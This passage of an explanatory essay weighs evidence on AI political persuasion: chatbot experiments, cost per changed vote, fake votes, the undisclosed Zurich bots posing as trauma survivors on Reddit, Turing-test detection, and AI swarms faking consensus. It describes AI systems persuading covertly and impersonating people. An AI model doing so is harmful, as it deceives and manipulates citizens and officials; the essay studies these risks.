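The last row suggests that most of the change in opinion disappears within weeks, but a small remainder lasts much longer. If the change faded at a steady rate, 40% remaining after one month would mean 16% after two and almost nothing after ten. The remainder is estimated at 1.9 points, but could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of the human persuaders had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

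The cost per person whose mind is still changed on voting day is therefore roughly two and a half times as high for conversations bought a month before the vote as for those bought the evening before. For conversations bought ten months before, it is about seven times as high. This gives every campaign a reason to buy late, when advertising is already most expensive.

### Signatures and donations

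Sellers of influence often sell actions instead of changes in opinion, and different things affect each. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked 14,779 British adults to sign one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

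The versions of the chatbot that changed the most opinions did not gain the most signatures, and the two effects were uncorrelated across 15 combinations of model and instruction. Telling the chatbot to argue with facts was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for gaining signatures. It still raised signatures by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a chatbot free to mix all the strategies. The chatbot changed opinions mainly among people who didn't yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

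In the experiment that raised signing by 19.7 points, average support for the petitions rose by 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 56th. A petition can therefore gain many names while the public's views hardly change. The signatories are real people who agree with what they signed, so checking for forgery would not remove them. They resemble Lohmann's near-indifferent moderates, who used to stay at home. A council official who judges the strength of feeling by the number of names will overestimate it.

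Models can also persuade people to give money. In the last experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while a model increased it by 21 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tests models' influence on financial and health decisions with real stakes, using participants in Britain, the United States and India. It records how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from whether they work.

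### When nobody pays people to listen

Nearly all these numbers come from people whom researchers paid to pay attention, and results for advertisements show roughly how much that matters. Chen, Kalla and Le found that a campaign video gained 13.5 points of support in a survey. In their cost estimate, Chen and colleagues assume 0.05 points for ordinary video advertising. Part of that gap has other causes, since a vote for a candidate is harder to change than an opinion on tuition fees and the survey participants answered within minutes of watching. Even so, the survey figure would be a poor basis for an advertising budget, and the chatbots' 20 points come from the same kind of survey.

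The basic income experiment compared open debate with quiet persuasion by chatbots in a single group of participants. Open debate increased the share of supporters by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of quiet persuasion increased it by about one, which is too small to distinguish from zero on that measure. The researchers paid the 3,160 participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, and chose basic income because it touches on work and money and would come up naturally. The chatbot still raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered it. Among those who did, the effect was about a fifth of that of open debate. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received over twice as many arguments, but their views changed no more than those of other participants.

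Participants also rated the persuading chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. An operator who pushes harder for a bigger effect would presumably lose more of its audience. Operators can't rely on people to bring up politics, either. The researchers cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026.

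Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. This may have made them resist harder, or politely tell the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. Politeness is unlikely to be the main explanation for the results, since it would hardly last ten months or make people give away their own money. Resistance depends on who people think they are talking to. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that ChatGPT succeeded less often at talking people out of misconceptions about economics when they had reason to think it partisan. A sockpuppet account that hides who is behind it avoids this penalty until it is exposed.

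Opposing sides may be able to use the same chatbot, but no participant in these studies heard from a model on each side. The debates that Salvi and colleagues staged come closest, because participants had to argue the opposing case themselves. In three of the four conditions, participants tended to finish closer to the side they had argued than to their opponent's. They tended to finish closer to their opponent's side only when they debated GPT-4 with access to their personal data.

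## What it costs to change one mind

Outside an experiment, a campaign has to find its own listeners, and many estimates of what AI persuasion costs leave out that expense. *Tailored Truths* (2025), for example, puts the cost of debating with everyone in an American town of 50,000 at about $50, or a tenth of a cent each, assuming all of them can be approached online. Chen and colleagues spent between two and four dollars to find each person willing to talk to a political chatbot.

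### As persuasive as a video

The researchers first tested whether a chatbot was more persuasive than ordinary campaign material. The first experiment had 5,198 participants from Prolific, or 5,150 in the published version, which Hedrih (2026) summarises in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* Some talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about lower college fees for immigrants without legal status. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher explained why he supported the idea, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The researchers used training materials for door-to-door canvassers to write the chatbot's instructions, which were to listen, show compassion and use simple words. The chatbot told some participants it was human, which made no difference.

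Support for the policy rose by about 13 percentage points after either the chat or the teacher's video. Five weeks later, about 5 points of the increase remained in both groups.

The second experiment replaced the long video with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds and used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It had 5,267 participants and covered two more issues, the minimum wage and which toilets transgender people may use. The chatbot and the advertisements won over about the same share of people. The advertisements did 0.06 points better on the five-point agreement scale.

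### Three ways to find a listener

The researchers then tried three ways to recruit people for conversations. They bought advertisements on Meta, bought more that offered $1 for a chat, and worked out the price of a participant on Prolific.

| Source of listeners | Spending on recruitment | Conversations | Cost of each, including computing | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement | $199.74 | 55 | $3.68 | $74 |
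| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $264.35 | 102 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | – | – | $2.39 | $48 |

A "vote" here means one more person who supports the policy, and nobody actually voted. The last column is the cost per vote, which is the cost of a conversation divided by 0.05, the effect that remained after five weeks. A conversation counted if the person sent at least one message. In the test with the $1 reward, only 73 of the 102 people sent a second. If only those 73 count, a conversation cost $3.67 and a vote $73, so some of the apparent saving came from people who sent only one message.

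The $100 per vote for advertising is based on a price of about $50 per thousand views (5 cents each), which political practitioners gave the researchers for YouTube video in the 2024 campaign. The published version has nearly the same range for chatbots, $48 to $75.

Chatbots looked cheaper, but few people could be recruited at those prices. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would yield about 5,500 votes. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement with the $1 offer, fewer than 1% had a conversation of two messages or more. Showing it to half of all American adults would yield about 57,000 votes. That estimate may be too high, because a university placed the advertisement and people tend to respond more readily to universities than to other organisations. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and yield 21,000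 votes.

At the same response rate, if everyone in the town of 50,000 saw the Meta advertisement, only about 440 people, less than 1%, would talk to the chatbot and 22 would change their minds, at a total cost of roughly $1,600. Those 22 votes might still be worth having, because turnout in local council elections is only about 15%, according to *Tailored Truths*.

### Changing one assumption at a time

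This part recalculates the costs from Chen and colleagues' figures under different assumptions. A conversation on Meta cost $3.68, of which $0.05 was computing. If computing were free, a conversation would cost $3.63, and the cost per vote would fall from $74 to $73. If people were already talking to the chatbot and nobody had to recruit them, only the $0.05 would remain, and a vote would cost $1.

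Both results depend most on an assumption about how much of a survey effect survives outside the survey. Chen and colleagues asked 17 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advertisement's effect would survive on YouTube. The 12 who answered gave a median of 14%, with answers ranging from 1% to 60%. The researchers used 1%, partly because experts tend to overestimate persuasion. For the chatbot, they assumed 100%, which they list among the study's limitations.

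| Share of the survey effect that survives | Advertisement | Chatbot, listeners found on Meta | Chatbot, listeners already there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for advertisements, 100% for chatbots | $100 | $74 | $1 |
| The same, with free computing | $100 | $73 | $0 |
| 14% for both | $7 | $526 | $7 |
| 1% for both | $100 | $7,360 | $100 |

If 14% of the effect survives for both the advertisement and the chatbot, 5 points becomes 0.7 points. An advertisement then costs 5 cents ÷ 0.007, or about $7 per vote, and a conversation with someone found on Meta costs $3.68 ÷ 0.007, or about $526 per vote. Whenever the two shares are equal, the costs per vote differ only by the prices of exposure, $3.68 and 5 cents, a ratio of about 74 to 1. The chatbot is therefore cheaper per vote only if the surviving share of its effect is more than about 74 times the advertisement's. Chen and colleagues assumed it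 was 100 times.

So even a chatbot that kept all of its effect outside the survey would beat advertising on cost only if advertisements kept less than about 1.4% of theirs, and the experts' median estimate is ten times that. At Google's own figures for these advertisements, $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, the $100 would fall to roughly $5 to $16 even if only 1% of the effect survived.

There is a reasonable case for discounting the chatbot's effect less than that of advertisements. Much of the discount on advertisements covers people who never really watched, whereas someone who types a reply has clearly given the conversation some attention, and the $3.68 already leaves out everyone who ignored the invitation. But the transcripts showed that people from Meta engaged less than people from Prolific, and nobody asked the Meta users afterwards what they thought. Perhaps half the effect would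 remain, or a fifth, but at the experts' median for advertising, neither figure changes which is cheaper.

Better models don't change this either. Chen, Kalla and Le later found that chatbots were about one and a half times as persuasive as an advertisement on immigration, and a little over twice as persuasive on the minimum wage. This lowers the ratio the chatbot has to overcome from 74 to about 49 for immigration and 32 for the minimum wage. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the general point that some content reaches hundreds of times more people than typical content, while hardly any is hundreds of times more persuasive.

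### Posting where people already read

Influence operations have long been able to avoid paying for exposure. A troll who comments under a newspaper's story reaches the newspaper's audience, so before language models, much of the extra cost of each comment was the writer's time. In 2023, Musser estimated how much of that time a model could save.

Musser's calculation took the speed of reviewing a model's drafts from studies of programmers using AI tools, which estimated that reviewing is two to ten times as fast as writing. Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from the ranges for review speed, troll-farm wages and troll-farm output. On average, a model saved money once one in four of its outputs was usable. If three in four were usable, an operator would save about $3 million over ten million posts, or roughly two-thirds of the writing cost. The savings could plausibly range from $430,000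 to $9.4 million, mostly because little is known about what trolls earn and how fast they write.

Ten million posts is a realistic number for a government. From data Twitter released on accounts it had removed, Musser estimated that operations linked to Serbia and Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million times by the end of 2021.

Musser also asked whether AI companies could cancel the savings by detecting propagandists and closing their accounts. If propagandists had no other model to use, a company would have to catch about 4% of outputs to make them return to human writers. If they could download a slightly worse model and run it themselves, monitoring could add at most about $740,000 to the cost of ten million posts. Governments had little reason to train their own model, since doing so would save money only after about 410 million posts.

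The most dated assumption in Musser's analysis is that a person reviews the text, since the recent Iranian and Chinese campaigns largely did without reviewers. Operators like them save close to 100% of the cost of writing, though Musser suspected that maintaining the accounts often costs more than the writing.

These figures don't give a cost per changed mind, because nobody knows how many minds a post changes. If a hundred people read each post, a human writer at 44 cents per post costs $4.40 per thousand readers, about what Google charges for video ads, and a model would cost almost nothing. But posts like Spamouflage's may have no real readers, in which case they change no minds, however little the text costs.

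### A chatbot that people already use

The $1 vote describes a company whose users already talk to its chatbot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* comes close to a field test of that case. Its participants were registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and those who already used another chatbot could transfer their saved preferences. Participants used the study's chatbot for four weeks before it began arguing about universal basic income.

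After five weeks, only a third of the people assigned to the persuading chatbot had seen it mention the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested money questions on the home page, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. They estimate that reaching 60% without those changes would have taken 11 more weeks.

Quiet persuasion raised support by 1 point, compared with 21 for an open debate, so about 5% of the survey effect remained, or 9% on the finer scale that combines three questions. These figures are the closest available measure of the share that Chen and colleagues set at 100%. The match is imperfect because the people they found on Meta had at least agreed to discuss the subject.

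The company already pays for the conversations, so the extra computing would cost it little. Adding a 500-token instruction to every turn of 80 five-turn conversations costs about 2 cents per user at the price of OpenAI's cheapest model. If one user in a hundred changes their mind, that is $2 per changed mind. A cheaper model might persuade less well, but the cost could rise 50-fold before it reached the $100 that Chen and colleagues estimated for advertising.

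The larger cost may be lost customers. The persuading chatbot's users were only 0.14 points less willing to stay on a five-point scale, and they didn't send noticeably fewer messages during the study, but the researchers were paying them to talk. Suppose that persuasion drove away one user in a hundred and that each user was worth $100 to the company. The company would then lose $1 for every user it tried to persuade and $100 for every mind it changed. At that rate, it would do as well to buy advertisements instead.

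There is some evidence that open persuasion would put off more people than quiet persuasion. Participants rated the open debate 1.55 standard deviations higher than an ordinary chat as an attempt to persuade, and the quiet version 0.13 higher. When the researchers gave the same opening messages to a chatbot told to persuade openly, a program that predicts which replies people prefer scored its answers lower.

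Still, one point is twenty times the 0.05 points that Chen and colleagues assumed for an advertisement. Among ten million users, it would be 100,000 people. An advertisement shown once to the same ten million would win over 5,000 and cost $500,000. The one-point estimate is uncertain, since the data fit anything from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7, and it comes from eight weeks of paid use. The study's researchers say that an effect this small could matter in a close election.

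### Who gains

Language models offer a new kind of campaign to a landlord who has to find residents through Meta, and the model itself is a negligible part of the cost. The landlord might save more by using AI to make an ordinary advertisement. A video that costs $1,000 to make and is shown to 50,000 people adds 2 cents to the cost of reaching each of them. With an effect of 0.05 points, that is $40 per vote on top of the $100 for showing it, so making the video for free would cut the total by more than a quarter. A national campaign that spreads the same $1,000 over 42 million viewers would save almost nothing per vote.

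The gain is much larger for anyone who already has an audience and lacked only the staff to talk to it. Companies that run chatbots are the clearest case, but political campaigns also have an audience, because they have voters' phone numbers. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns in the 2026 midterm elections that let AI models hold text conversations with voters, thousands of them in a day. One of these campaigns is run for Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI". Some of the systems only record what voters care about, and others try to change their minds.

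The cost of winning a vote by text depends mostly on how many people reply. If a text costs 2 cents and one person in a hundred answers, a conversation costs $2, not much less than on Prolific. If one in ten answers, a conversation costs 20 cents and a vote costs $4, assuming the whole 5-point effect survives. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that campaigns already send billions of texts in each election. If every campaign can afford to hold conversations, the share of voters who reply will probably fall.

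Some voters now start the conversation themselves. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that people used chatbots to research their ballots before the midterms. The basic income chatbot rarely got this kind of chance to persuade someone. These users are a tiny minority so far, though. Requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in late September, and people who raise politics with a chatbot probably have the opinions that are hardest to change.

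A candidate can benefit from a chatbot without owning it. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a group that encourages liberals to seek office, claims that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots tell voters about them. If that is right, a campaign could reach voters who use chatbots for little more than the cost of publishing text that the models pick up. But it would compete with every other campaign that can produce such text just as cheaply, and the company that runs the chatbot would still decide which text users see.

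## Experiments on apparent popularity and on spotting bots

A fake crowd is meant to persuade by its size, so its arguments don't have to be good. Buying two hundred comments against the cap on short lets pays off for the landlord only if readers care that two hundred people seem to agree. The chatbot experiments don't show whether they do, because each participant talked to one persuader and wasn't told what other people thought. Sociologists were testing how people are influenced by others' choices long before language models existed, and one of the best-known experiments used pop songs.

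### Songs with a download count

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors, chosen at random, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were split into eight "worlds" and also saw how many earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world, so its popularity developed separately in all eight. The researchers used the downloads of visitors who saw no counts to measure how good each song was.

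In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular and the unpopular ones less popular than among visitors who saw no counts. A song's success also varied more from world to world than between random halves of the group without counts. Almost any result was possible, except that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

All the downloads in this experiment were real. But if a few early downloads, which are partly luck, can influence later visitors, someone could pay for fake ones to get the same effect. The results also suggest a limit, since a high download count seldom made the worst songs popular.

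Visitors had no earlier opinion of the bands and little to lose by choosing a bad song. The landlord's campaign resembles this situation more than a presidential campaign does, because few residents will have thought much about short lets. Salganik and colleagues suspected that social influence is far stronger in real markets, where advertising and critics add to it.

They ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random positions. The second time, visitors in the eight worlds saw one column with the most downloaded song at the top, and both inequality and unpredictability increased. A ranked list tells people what others chose and also puts those choices where people look first. Social media platforms rank posts partly by engagement, so fake likes could influence even readers who never look at the count, by moving a post up the ranking.

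### One added vote

For *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor spent five months adding fake votes to new comments on a news-sharing site similar to Reddit. They could not name the site for legal reasons, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. Out of 101,281 comments, they gave 4,049 a single up-vote and 1,942 a single down-vote, and left the others alone.

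The next person to see a comment with a fake up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it. Such comments ended with scores 25% higher on average. Comments with a fake down-vote also got more down-votes, but people correcting it added enough extra up-votes that the final score hardly changed.

A comment's score can rise because readers judge it more kindly or, on a site where most votes are up-votes, because more of them vote. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the researchers could separate these two causes because they saw the same users vote many times. The fake votes brought in more voters, though not a noticeably different kind of voter. They also changed the proportion of up-votes that groups of users gave, so at least part of the effect was a change in judgment.

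A fake up-vote helped comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not those on economics, IT or general news, and it isn't clear why. Duncan Watts, one of the researchers behind the song experiment, asked whether users would correct fake down-votes only on a site with a generally positive mood.

In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) used a program that randomly upvoted, downvoted or did nothing to new posts and comments on Reddit. It cast about 129,000 fake votes over five months, and Reddit never blocked it.

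| Where the researchers added one vote | Final score after an up-vote | Final score after a down-vote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, unnamed site | +25% | little change |
| Posts, Reddit | +11% | −5% |
| Comments, Reddit | no reliable change | −37% |

The results from the two sites probably differ because the sites order comments differently. The unnamed site listed them by time. Reddit puts the highest-scoring ones first and by default shows only the top 200, so a comment with an early down-vote moves down the page, and readers who never see it can't correct its score. The Reddit averages also depend heavily on a few posts and comments with very high scores. One early up-vote made a post 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000 points.

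Either way, something that sells for a fraction of a cent measurably changed what thousands of readers saw. Yet Glenski and Weninger cite a survey in which Reddit users thought other people's votes had little influence on their own.

But neither experiment asked readers their opinion on the comment's subject. Someone can up-vote a witty complaint about holiday flats and still want the cap. A councillor who judges residents' opinions by the scores under a news story would still be misled, so buying votes makes more sense for a client who wants to fool an official than for one who wants to change residents' minds.

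A false lead can also fade. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how this could happen. Even if most people follow the crowd, the better option's share grows when a substantial minority choose what they think is best. That growth gives the next people a reason to choose it too, so the better option can recover even from a small share. A client with a weak case would have to keep adding fake support or get the decision made before the lead disappears.

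### Groups of machines that agree

A vote shows agreement without giving reasons, but a language model can generate twenty fake neighbours who each explain, in their own way, why they hate the cap. Psychologists have studied this kind of pressure since the 1950s, when Solomon Asch found that many people would give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after a group of actors had given it. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) separates two reasons for conforming: people may think the others are more likely to be right, or they may want to be accepted and avoid friction.

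Evidence on whether machines can pressure people to conform is mixed. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reviews versions of Asch's experiment with robots. In one, people did not conform, in another they did, and in a third, children went along with the robots while adults tended to resist. *More Isn't Always Better* reports that the wish to be accepted is generally weaker with machines but can grow when they look or act more human. It also reports that several AI personas that share a participant's identity can make people more willing to donate. An account posing as a neighbour seems much more human than a robot does, so the robot experiments probably understate its influence.

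The most detailed recent experiment, reported in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), had mixed groups of people and AI agents describe an ambiguous figure made of geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired everyone at random, collected a written description from each partner, and showed it to the other with a score for how similar the two were. Nobody was told who their partner was. The researchers varied the share of agents from none to three-quarters and measured how alike the descriptions were at the end.

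With one agent for every seven people, descriptions ended up 8% more alike than in groups without agents, and the agents mostly adapted to the people. With one agent for every two people, they ended up 23% less alike, and from that share upwards people adapted to the agents' wording more than the agents adapted to theirs. When agents made up three-quarters of the group, descriptions were again about as alike as they had been with a few agents, but they now followed the agents' wording. Groups led by people talked about a sitting rabbit, while groups led by agents listed triangles and squares.

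The agents' descriptions were already alike before the first round because they came from the same model, not because the agents had agreed on a plan. When the researchers told the agents to stick to their own wording, the group agreed less, but the agents had more influence over which ideas survived. A smaller model had much less influence.

People were reluctant to borrow phrases from partners they took for AI, but they adopted those phrases as they became common in the group. However, the players' task was to converge, and the answer didn't matter to them. A resident arguing about the flat upstairs cares about the outcome and so has more reason to resist.

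Political topics have produced a quite different result. In a preliminary study, *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) placed participants on a five-by-five grid and had them choose and revise statements on a polarizing topic over eight rounds. Networks that were half AI ended up less polarized than all-human networks. A campaign would give its agents a side to push, so the finding is only weak evidence about manipulation, but it suggests that the mere presence of AI agents doesn't polarize a group.

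Simple encouragement from a machine seems to do very little. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users $1 awards, some from an account that looked human and some from one that introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop". Each award came with a reason, such as praise for the user's logic or a win in a lottery. Across 2,442 cases, including a control group that got no award, the awards did not lead people to post more or to attract more votes and replies. Lottery awards from the bot were followed by less activity, but the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for this, so the result may be due to chance. The researchers tested compliments rather than opinions, and they avoided politics.

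### The undisclosed bots on r/changemyview

In the months before April 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum whose members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The members didn't know they were in an experiment. A member who changes their mind, or finds their view seriously challenged, can award the commenter a symbol called a delta.

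According to The Decoder, the researchers' accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 deltas, or one for every 13 comments. The accounts claimed whatever identity suited the argument, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* describes a second program that read users' profiles so that the replies could fit them. The researchers wrote none of the comments but checked each one for harm before posting it.

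The researchers told the moderators afterwards and sent them a link to a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). The moderators made the experiment public and complained to the university. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first declined to block publication. Its ethics commission thought the risks were minimal and the insights important. Then Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), the university said the researchers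 themselves had decided not to publish.

The ethics of the study got most of the attention, but its 137 deltas are also hard to interpret. Each came from someone who had asked for counterarguments, in a forum that encourages people to change their minds. Nobody checked later whether the new views lasted, and the deltas cover only the people who wrote the posts, not other readers. Human commenters earn deltas too, so the total means little without a fair comparison, which is difficult because people choose which posts to answer.

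Being invited to argue probably helps a great deal. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* found that open persuasion worked far better than unannounced persuasion. The bots on r/changemyview hid that they were bots but argued only with people who wanted an argument, so that study tested covert identity in something close to an open debate.

The experiment also did not test faked agreement, since the deltas measure the effect of arguments. It did show that an account can post under an invented life story for months without being caught. One moderator objected particularly to comments that falsely claimed to come from a Black man or a survivor of sexual assault. Readers give such comments extra weight because few people can truthfully write them, and a language model removes the work of inventing a believable one.

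### Telling people from machines

The moderators found out because the researchers told them, which suggests that the comments didn't stand out. But nobody had asked members to look for AI. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) tested people who were looking for it. Participants held two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then decided which was the person. They picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it had been told to play a particular kind of human. They picked GPT-4o, which had no such instruction, 21% of the time, about as often as ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

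An unprompted chatbot is fairly easy to spot, but an operator can remove most of the clues with a little effort. Participants had to choose which of the two, chatbot or real person, was human, so in 73% of the conversations with GPT-4.5 they also took the real person for the machine.

Online readers usually can't question a commenter for five minutes, but they can check the account's age and history. A bot account whose owner has built up or bought a history will pass that check too.

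When most comments are human, even a reader with some skill at spotting AI will wrongly flag many of them. Suppose a reader flags 60% of AI comments and 20% of human ones. In a thread of 1,000 comments, 50 of them AI, the reader flags 30 AI comments and 190 human ones, so 86% of the flagged comments are human. If half the comments are AI, the reader flags 300 AI comments and 100 human ones, so 25% of the flagged comments are human.

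### What suspicion does to real people

Something similar happened in the comments on the Retraction Watch article. One reader described a close-knit Reddit group for players of a 15-year-old video game, knew many of them well, and had no doubt they were human. Another replied that some of them were worth double-checking, since Reddit was "basically 95% bots". A third wrote that something they read online changes their mind only if they feel they are talking to a person, and that they would become impossible to persuade if AI comments became common.

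The experiments give some support for that last reaction. Players in the description game resisted wording they took to be a machine's, and in the awards experiment people were more likely to write back to the account that looked human. Both results concern a single suspected machine, so they don't show how much readers discount everyone else's comments once they know that some are fake. The models of fake posts in earlier sections predict that readers will discount all comments, and a resident with an honest complaint can do little about it.

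The "liar's dividend" is the benefit a politician gets by dismissing a true story as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2023), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested it in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who read reports about real politicians' scandals and then one of several responses. In two of the responses, the politician claimed the story was misinformation, as EGAP's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* explains. The politician either argued that nobody can know what is true these days, or blamed opponents and appealed to supporters' loyalty.

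Both responses raised support for the politician, including among supporters of the other party, and worked better than silence or an apology. They worked against written reports but largely failed against video. Trust in the media did not fall, so the claim seems to help the politician in that case without making people more doubtful of the media in general, at least after one exposure. In another of the experiments, a fact-check eliminated the benefit.

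None of the politicians in these experiments dismissed apparent public support as fake. A councillor who dislikes the cap could do so by saying that bots wrote the letters in favour of it. This may be easier than denying a scandal, because letters and comments are text, the kind of evidence the excuse worked against, and rarely come with a video. Some of the letters may also really be fake, which makes the claim hard to refute without checking names one by one.

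### The case for fabricated consensus

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that there will soon be a much better tool for exploiting these weaknesses. They expect swarms of AI agents that coordinate without supervision, join online communities, adapt to how people there behave, and make it appear that everybody agrees. They add that the outcome is not settled.

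*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) applies the argument to Africa and describes how an operator might build the personas in such a swarm. Each could combine a name, an accent, religious symbols, regional references and political memories, so that a community mistakes it for a real member. The paper presents this as a plausible scenario.

The best-supported step is that agents can pass as members of a community. The Zurich accounts did this, although a person approved every comment and the accounts were not posing as a crowd.

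There is also good evidence that visible agreement changes what people choose, but it comes from studies of downloads, votes and names for a shape. Schroeder and colleagues' argument depends on the same effect holding for political convictions. Nobody has tested this by showing some readers a thread with many fake supporters and others the same arguments from one account. Without that comparison, the effect of the crowd can't be separated from the effect of the extra arguments.

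Adding more agents may not increase agreement, either. In the description game, groups agreed least when a third of the members were agents. If political forums work the same way, a swarm might have to either stay small and nudge opinion or outnumber everyone else. To make up three-quarters of a thread with 20 genuine commenters, a swarm would need 60 accounts, which would cost about €5 at last year's average price for Facebook accounts. In a thread with 2,000 genuine commenters, it would need 6,000 accounts, costing about €500, and that many new accounts would be much easier to notice. Local forums look the most vulnerable, because a few regulars are taken to represent a whole town.

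In between, the swarm might only spoil the conversation. That would disappoint a client who wants support for something new, but it would satisfy the landlord if the council saw no agreement and left the rules alone.

The largest extrapolation is from changing a conversation to changing an election. One chatbot that argued quietly for eight weeks hardly moved opinion, and it is unknown whether a fake crowd would do better or whether its effect would last. But an operation aimed at officials can succeed without changing an election or persuading any resident, if the officials mistake the comments for public opinion. Linvill thinks the operators of Storm-1516 hope for this.

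## Records of real operations, from hired trolls to AI agents

Governments and firms paid for networks of fake accounts long before language models existed. Court cases, leaked emails and the platforms' own investigations show roughly what some of those networks cost and whom they reached. These records provide a baseline for the operations of 2026, in which AI often writes the comments and sometimes runs the accounts.

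### When people typed every post

The best-known troll farm was the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans on social media around the 2016 presidential election. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, a team of 400 produced almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, spread over 470 pages, accounts and groups, and reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook. American prosecutors, who indicted the agency in 2018, put the monthly budget of the wider project it belonged to at more than $1.25 million in September 2016.

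A thousand items a week is only two and a half per employee, while the slowest hired writers in Musser's estimates manage five posts an hour. Part of the gap comes from what the figures cover. The thousand items must leave out most of the agency's output, because Twitter later counted about 176,000 tweets from its accounts in the ten weeks before the election. The 400 employees include many who worked on audiences outside the United States, and prosecutors counted only a little over eighty people on the American project. If those eighty wrote all the tweets and other items, each produced about 230 a week, or roughly two working days' writing at the middle of Musser's range. The agency also had departments for graphics, data analysis and search engines. A language model would therefore have taken over well under half of its work.

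The 126 million includes everyone who may have had at least one item appear in their feed over more than two years. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users during the 2016 campaign and matched their answers to the posts that could have appeared in each person's feed. One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposures to the Russian accounts' posts, and exposure was heaviest among people who already identified strongly as Republicans. In the last month of the campaign, users received about 25 times as many posts from national news media as from the Russian accounts. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

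This makes a large effect on Twitter users unlikely, but a small one could have escaped notice. Chen and colleagues assume an advertisement gains 0.05 points, and a survey of 1,500 people can't detect even a change many times that size. Eady and colleagues also measured only what voters thought, not what journalists or politicians concluded from the posts.

China's paid posters are known as the 50-cent party, after the fee people believed they earned per post. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument*, studied more than 43,000 posts documented in leaked emails from a propaganda office in one district of Ganzhou. Nearly all the writers were government employees who posted as part of their jobs, and the researchers found no evidence of a fee. They extrapolated from this one district to the whole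 country to get the estimate of 448 million posts a year that Musser cites.

The posters rarely argued with critics. They praised the country and the party, in bursts that tended to come when people might protest, and King, Pan and Roberts conclude that the aim was to change the subject. Those posts would cost $200 million at Musser's average wage, but that figure mostly reflects civil servants' time, not money that Beijing paid out and could now save. A salaried official who writes one more post costs the government nothing extra unless other work suffers.

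### The first to switch

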